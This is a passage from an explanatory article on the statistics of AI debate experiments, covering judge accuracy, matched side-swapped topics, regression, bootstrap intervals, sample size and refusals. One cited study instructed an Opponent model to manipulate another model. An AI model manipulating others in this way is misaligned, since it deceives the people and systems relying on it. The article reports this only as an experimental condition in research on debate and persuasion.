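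The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each subject had ten specific questions, each with one true and one false statement to defend. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote their speeches simultaneously, and a transcript swap turned the 100 debates into 200. About half of the judges started with a correct general belief about the subject and half with an incorrect one.

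The rise in human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is an increase from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. With two answers to choose from, judges who started below 50% would improve even if the debate merely left them guessing, and 53 out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing (p of about 0.18). The comparison group heard a single AI consultant argue for one answer, and its accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. That group started ten points higher, so it had less to gain from a shift towards guessing. Debate may well help more than a consultant, but the difference in final accuracy, about nine points, could be due to chance.

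The sample also limits the benefit of the transcript swap. The swap can balance order on average, but with 92 people and 200 versions, most versions had no human reader, so the experiment can't show how people respond to the two versions of the same debate.

In another experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the reported p-value is 1.0. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting improved more clearly, from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028).

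The judge models started with very different accuracy from the human judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). A judge that is already right 85% of the time has far more room to get worse than to improve. Comparing people and models fairly would require questions on which both start with similar accuracy.

### Several debates per judge

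Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead used their judges repeatedly. They screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single consultant. GPT-4o argued in both. A session took about 11 minutes, and judges completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultant sessions.

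Those averages imply that only about 51 people judged debates, while all 68 took part in consultancies. The study therefore only partly compares the same people across the two formats.

Reusing judges greatly reduces the number of people to recruit, though by less than the number of sessions suggests. Some people are better judges than others, so one person's verdicts tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between verdicts from the same judge were 0.1, the 448 debates would provide about as much information as 250 verdicts from separate people, which is still five times the number of judges. A mixed-effects model can account for this correlation.

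| Judges' prior beliefs | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Overall, judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). Rahman and colleagues emphasise that this advantage was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics. But debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Without the judges' initial accuracy, a reader could easily conclude that debate works better on people with mainstream views.

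In this experiment, judges could question the debaters, so each session produced its own transcript. This is closer to how a supervisor would use debate, but the result depends partly on how well each judge asks questions, which the experimenter can't separate from how well the judge weighs the answers.

Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change only with judge models, so the study doesn't show how people judge climate debates. On the COVID-19 claims, judge models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, and those without such a role were right 69.8% of the time.

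### When people are the debaters

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters. They held 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side proposes a motion and the other opposes it, with six turns per debate. Five raters judged each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It scored higher than the human debaters on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

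A win rate of 51.2% can't be a share of 100 debates, so it is probably 256 of the 500 individual verdicts. If those verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 56%. If the five raters of each debate always agreed, there would be only 100 independent results, and the interval would run from 41% to 61%. The correct interval is somewhere between these two, so the figure supports the claim that the model was roughly competitive with these debaters, but not that it was better.

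How well the model's 51.2% win rate reflects its skill also depends on how topics and sides were assigned, which Belluzzo and colleagues do not describe in their abstract. Suppose the easier side wins 70% of debates between equally skilled opponents. If a coin toss decided the sides, luck would typically move the model's win rate by about two points, which matters little here. If the human debaters chose their own topics or sides, they may have had the easier task in most debates, and the win rate would then understate the model's skill.

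The sixth-place ranking is less informative than the win rate because it compares the model's average over 100 debates with human debaters' averages over about five each, if the debates were evenly spread. Five debates can't be split equally between proposing and opposing, and a few easy motions could raise a human debater several places in the ranking.

Full matching isn't possible with human debaters, but an experimenter can still match on the topic. One person proposes the motion against the model, and a different person opposes the same motion against the model. The model starts afresh in each debate. It defends both sides of every motion, and so do the people as a group. With 50 motions, this takes the same 100 debates. Any advantage of one side cancels in the model's overall win rate, but a comparison between two individual people would still depend on the motions they drew.

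No way of assigning opponents and sides would remove differences in how people and models produce their speeches. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), ten people and several AI systems debated in random pairings, and the researchers separately analysed 30 of the debates between people and AI. The people spoke aloud, and software transcribed their speeches. As is normal in spoken debate, they rarely cited references, so they received lower marks for their use of sources. Exchanging sides would not remove this disadvantage. Asking everyone to type, with the same time limit and access to sources, would remove some of it, but the experiment would then measure how well people write arguments instead of how well they speak.

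## Analysing a full crossed experiment

Suppose models A and B debate 25 topics in the sequential format, with the full matched set of four debates on each topic. Three judges read every transcript, so there are 100 debates and 300 verdicts. The results below are invented, but a real experiment would need the same calculations.

### One row per verdict

The data table has one row for each verdict. It begins like this:

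| Topic | Transcript | A's side (x) | A's slot (z) | Judge | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

As before, x is +1 when A defends side 1, and z is +1 when A speaks first. The transcript number shows which verdicts are about the same speeches and is needed later in the analysis.

### Scoring each topic

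Each topic gives both models each side and each speaking slot equally often, so A's share of the 12 verdicts on a topic is already a fair comparison. These are the 25 scores:

| Verdicts for A, out of 12 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A wins 167 verdicts, or 55.7%. The topic scores have a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points, so the standard error is 11.2/√25, or 2.2 points. The 95% interval runs from 51.0% to 60.3%, using a multiplier of 2.06 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only 25 topics.

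The same method works for speaking order. For each topic, the experimenter subtracts A's win rate as second speaker from its win rate as first speaker, then averages the 25 differences and calculates the standard error from their spread.

Three reasonable tests of whether A is better give different p-values. The sign test counts 12 topics for A, four for B and nine splits, so p = 0.077. The second test reverses the signs of the topic margins in every combination, as with the Llama scores earlier. It uses the size of each margin and gives p = 0.027. A t-test on the topic scores gives p of about 0.018. As with the versions of McNemar's test, the experimenter should choose one test in advance.

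### The regression

Logistic regression estimates several effects at once. Its simplest version here has the four terms from the earlier equation, and the four runs contain all the information it uses:

| Run | A's side | A's slot | Wins for A, out of 75 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | side 1 | first | 47 | 0.52 |
| 2 | side 1 | second | 40 | 0.13 |
| 3 | side 2 | first | 44 | 0.35 |
| 4 | side 2 | second | 36 | −0.08 |

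The regression has four terms for four runs, so it reproduces these log-odds exactly. The estimates are 0.23 for A's advantage (θ), 0.10 for side 1 (δ), 0.20 for speaking first (γ) and −0.01 for the interaction (κ).

The three judges chose A in 60, 56 and 51 of their 100 verdicts each. The regression's outcome is "A wins", so each judge's term measures how far that judge leans towards A compared with the other two. This is the judge-by-model interaction discussed earlier. The terms are about +0.18, +0.01 and −0.19, and including them in the regression hardly changes θ.

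The side term needs more care, because δ is now an average over all 25 topics. Moniri's golf and Santa Claus topics were completely one-sided in the debates between copies, but in opposite directions. A regression with a single side term would average them to roughly zero and treat both as evenly matched. A fuller equation lets topics differ:

logit P(A wins) = θ + aₜ + μⱼ + (δ + dₜ)x + γz + κxz + uₛ

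- aₜ is the amount by which A's advantage on topic t differs from its average advantage.
- dₜ is the amount by which the side effect on topic t differs from the average side effect.
- μⱼ is judge j's lean towards A.
- uₛ is the luck of transcript s, such as an unusually good speech by A, which affects all three judges.

The fuller equation usually gives a larger θ, because averaging over lopsided topics shrinks the difference between the models. If the effect of side has a standard deviation of 2 across topics, a θ of 0.23 in the simple regression corresponds to about 0.36 in the fuller one. The larger figure describes A's advantage on a single topic, and the smaller one its results over the whole list.

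### Fixed and random effects

A regression can treat the topics or judges as fixed or random effects. With fixed effects, each topic or judge gets its own coefficient, and the conclusions apply only to those topics or judges. With random effects, the regression treats the topics or judges as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies.

Random effects suit the topics here because the experimenter wants to know about debating in general, and 25 topics are enough to estimate a spread. Fitting a separate coefficient for each topic's side effect would exaggerate θ, as explained earlier, and the coefficient would be infinite for any topic on which side 1 won all 12 verdicts.

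The judges are better modelled as fixed effects, because three are too few to estimate how much judges vary. Even if we could observe each judge's lean without error, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of those leans would run from about half the estimate to six times it. For 25 topics, the interval would run from 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate. With fixed judge effects, the conclusion applies only to these three judges.

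*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) analysed the same data with motions as fixed effects and with motions as random effects. Four models debated 71 motions in six languages, and a similarity score measured how closely each new argument resembled an earlier one in the same debate. Chinese debates scored 0.0464 higher than English ones in both analyses. Fixed effects caused no infinite coefficients because the outcome was a continuous score instead of a win or a loss.

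The standard error, though, was 0.0033 with fixed effects and clustering by motion, which allows results on the same motion to be related, but 0.0027 with random effects. The random-effects model allowed some motions to produce more repetition than others but assumed the same language gap on every motion, which probably explains its smaller error. Leaving aₜ out of the debate regression would make the same mistake by assuming that A's advantage is equal on every topic.

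Lai's random-effects fits were also singular, meaning the software estimated the variation between motions as effectively zero, the edge of its possible range. This often happens when a model has more random terms than the data can support. The experimenter can then simplify the regression and take the interval from the topic scores or from resampling whole topics (described below).

### Verdicts that agree and debates that disagree

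Ordinary regression software treats the 300 rows as independent. They aren't, and the dependence works in both directions.

Three judges who read the same transcript tend to agree, since a weak speech looks weak to all of them, so their verdicts provide less information than three independent ones. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per transcript and ρ is the correlation between them. With three judges and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 2.2. If 100 transcripts are independent of each other, their 300 verdicts are equivalent to 300/2.2, or about 136, independent ones. One judge would have provided 100, so the other two add only 36. Ten judges would bring the total to about 156, and no number of judges could raise it above 167.

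On real data, the loss can be greater. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage.

Side-swapped debates on the same topic tend to have negatively correlated results, which brings the design effect below 1. For Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-7b, the correlation of −0.64 gives a design effect of 0.36.

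The invented experiment contains both kinds of dependence. The standard error of A's win rate is 2.9 points if all 300 verdicts are treated as independent, but 2.2 if it is computed from the topic scores. The second figure is lower because swapping sides tends to reverse A's result, and this effect is larger than that of the judges' agreement, which raises the standard error. If the sides of each topic were evenly matched, swapping them would not tend to reverse A's result, and the judges' agreement would make the correct standard error larger than 2.9.

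The same correlation can make one estimate more precise and another less precise. To find out whether judge 1 favours A more than judge 3 does, the experimenter compares their verdicts on the same transcripts. The judges' tendency to agree reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.0 points to about 4.4. However, agreement between verdicts makes it harder to estimate how often side 1 wins over the whole list. A side that is easy to argue tends to win all four debates on its topic, so when topics are lopsided, the 100 debates provide little more information than 25 would.

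### Many debates on one issue

More debates on the same topic make the result for that topic more precise, but they can't show whether it holds on other topics. Two experiments of similar size differ sharply in how well they can show this.

Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, ran 480 conversations about whether humans or natural processes are the main cause of climate change. One model, the Discussant, had no assigned position. The other, the Opponent, had to argue for human causes, for natural causes or neutrally, and in half the conversations its prompt also told it to manipulate the Discussant. Both models rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 6 before and after 20 rounds. The outcome was the change in the gap between their ratings, and no judge chose a winner.

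The experiment crossed two Discussant models, two Opponent models, three positions, two instructions and two wordings of the statement. This makes 48 combinations, and each had ten conversations:

| Discussant | Opponent | Change in the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | −1.26 | −1.52 to −0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −0.25 | −0.69 to 0.19 |
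| GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +0.83 | 0.36 to 1.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-6 Luna | +0.70 | 0.16 to 1.24 |

The analysis correctly counts each conversation as one observation, not each of the 19,200 messages. The crossed design also makes it possible to separate the effect of the Discussant's model from that of the Opponent's. The results are good evidence that the choice of models mattered on this issue.

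But the intervals show only how much the results would vary in new conversations about the causes of climate change. Luna's average rating as Discussant was already 5.91 out of 6 in favour of human causes before it read any arguments. Two copies of Luna might not converge in the same way on an issue where it had no firm opinion. Another 4,800 conversations about climate change wouldn't test this, and the two wordings are opposite statements about the same question, so they don't count as separate topics.

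Lai's main experiment was slightly smaller, with 426 debates, but it covered 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship. Each motion appeared once in each language, with the same models in the same roles. Lai subtracted the English score from the Chinese score on each motion and averaged the 71 differences. The gap was 0.047, with a 95% interval of 0.041 to 0.053 that includes the variation between motions. The gap would therefore probably appear on other motions of this kind, at least with these four models and this similarity score.

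A single debate per motion and language can't show which motions have the largest gaps. When Lai repeated ten motions, the one with the largest gap went from 0.102 to 0.020 and then 0.024. Even across many motions, much of the gap may come from how the score handles the two languages. On a subset of 30 motions, machine-translating the Chinese debates into English reduced the gap from 0.047 to 0.009.

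In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much more scores vary when problems come from few sources, using a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between random draws, compared with 9.2 points for ten variants of each of ten templates.

### An interval from whole topics

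The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Here it must draw whole topics, because drawing individual verdicts would break up the matched sets:

1. Draw 25 topics at random from the original 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all 12 verdicts on each topic together. If a topic appears twice, include its verdicts twice and label the copies as separate topics.
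3. Calculate A's win rate in the new sample, or refit the regression.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

For the invented data, this gives about 51% to 60%. The method is a good default because the experimenter doesn't need to specify how the judges or runs are correlated. It also works for quantities without a simple standard error, such as Bradley–Terry ratings.

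If several pairs of models debate the same topics, each resample should use the same topics for every pair. Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026) did this in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, a study of how the size of a meeting affects the opinions of six language models. They tested 161,280 combinations of model, topic and group members but resampled only the 14 debate topics, so their intervals reflect a sample of 14 topics rather than 161,280 observations. They treated the six models as fixed, so the intervals do not apply to other models.

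#### When topics are few

Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few topics. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On a coding benchmark, Qiu took all 40 tasks from a single repository, and the intervals never contained the true score. Resampling can't reveal variation between sources if the data contain only one.

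Assuming a large number of questions, Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many observations is approximately normal, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the estimate is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against these standard errors with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and correcting for related questions did not solve the problem in small samples.

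For a single model's accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. A Wilson interval on the 300 verdicts would wrongly treat them as independent. A Bayesian version of the fuller regression would follow their advice more closely, but with 25 topics its result would depend partly on the experimenter's prior assumptions about how much topics vary.

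A reasonable choice for 25 topics is to report the interval from the topic scores, which uses the larger multiplier, and the exact p-value from reversing the signs. With ten topics or fewer, the individual topic results are more informative than any interval.

### How many topics the sign test needs

The simplest case has two side-swapped debates per topic and one judge. The sign test counts only outright wins, so the calculation has two steps.

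The first step is to find how many outright wins are needed. If θ is 0.5, A takes 73% of the outright wins (the earlier ratio of 2.72 to 1). With 37 outright wins, the sign test is significant at the 5% level if one model has at least 25. A reaches 25 about 83% of the time, and 37 is the smallest number of outright wins that gives A at least an 80% chance of a significant lead.

The second step is to divide 37 by the share of topics that produce an outright winner. This share falls as the combined effect of side and order (s) grows:

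| Combined effect s | Topics with an outright winner | Topics needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 70 |
| 1 | 42% | 88 |
| 2 | 23% | 160 |
| 3 | 10% | 367 |

These figures are slightly higher than the earlier ones of 60 and 360, which came from comparing average scores. At s = 2, an experiment with 25 topics would produce about six outright wins. The result can be significant only if one model wins all six, which happens about 15% of the time. With a smaller difference in skill, such as θ = 0.25, the experiment needs about 130 outright wins instead of 37.

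Fewer topics split exactly evenly in the full experiment, because 12 verdicts leave more room for an uneven total. When comparing average scores, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level requires about 7.85 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)² topics. With the standard deviation of 11.2 points from the invented data, detecting a true win rate of 53% rather than 50% would take about 110 topics.

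Repeating debates on the same topics is a poor substitute for adding new topics. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By Miller's formula, even unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the models' relative strength varies between questions. Repeating debates has a similar limit if A's advantage depends on the topic.

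### Failed and refused debates

A missing debate leaves a matched set incomplete, and the right response depends on why the debate is missing. A network failure has little to do with who would have won, so the experimenter can run the debate again with the same settings. During one of Lai's experiments, the account with a model provider ran out of credit. Lai excluded the partial debates and resumed the run until all 426 debates were complete.

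Refusals are harder to handle because they depend on the motion and the side. If A refuses to argue against two of the 25 motions, four debates and 12 verdicts are missing. Half-finished sets bias the comparison, as explained earlier, and a regression can correct for this only if the sides of those two motions resemble those of the others.

The main analysis should therefore use the 23 complete topics. The experimenter can then add the two incomplete ones and calculate A's win rate twice, first giving A all 12 missing verdicts and then none. The two results differ by 4 percentage points. If A leads in both, its refusals can't explain the lead. Counting a refusal as a loss is also defensible if users would see it as a failure, but the experimenter should decide this in advance.

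Judges' replies can also be unusable. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of a model discuss multiple-choice questions and took the majority answer. They dropped replies that their software couldn't read and broke ties alphabetically. In the debates they released in full, the tie rule decided 321 of 3,240 majorities. If debaters were labelled A and B, this rule would give A every tie, so it is safer to count a tie as half a win for each. They also planned to test 18 models but ended up with 14, six of them from the Qwen family. They averaged the results of related models and based their main test on seven families, because similar models, like judges of the same transcript, don't provide independent evidence.

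### Many comparisons and early decisions

Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 54%. Holm's method keeps this chance at 5% or less. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Even an experiment with only two models allows many comparisons. The 9-point difference between judges 1 and 3 has a p-value of about 0.04 by itself, but it is the largest of three differences, and correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.13. Siahkamari and colleagues applied Holm's method to their six comparisons between pairs of models. For the manipulation instruction, they reported an uncorrected p-value of 0.018 in one of the four pairings, where the Opponent's own rating moved more. Multiplying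 by four to correct for the number of pairings gives 0.072, and they rightly describe these tests as exploratory.

The experimenter can prevent much of this by choosing one comparison as the main result before collecting data. For the planned experiment, this could be A's average win rate over all topics and judges. The plan should also fix the topics, the wording of each side, the prompts, the model versions, the statistical test and the rules for ties, reruns and refusals. It should state the number of topics, because adding topics until the result becomes significant produces too many false positives.

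Changes made after seeing the results belong in a separate check. Lai kept motions with possible translation problems in the main analysis, because removing them afterwards would have added another choice that could influence the result. In a separate analysis, leaving out all 20 of these motions reduced the gap only from 0.0469 to 0.0454.

### What to report

Miller suggests printing the number of question groups beside the number of questions, since a reader can't judge precision from the larger number alone. A report of a crossed debate experiment should state:

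- the topics, the wording of both sides and how the experimenter chose them
- the model versions, prompts, sampling settings and dates
- the numbers of topics, debates and verdicts
- the conditions that change within each matched set and those that stay fixed
- the average win rate, its interval and the method behind the interval
- the number of topics each model won and the number that split
- the estimated side and order effects, or the reason why the design can't separate them
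- the results for each judge
- the number of failed, refused and unreadable results and how the analysis counted them
- all the comparisons, with the planned ones marked
- a link to the data, with one row per verdict
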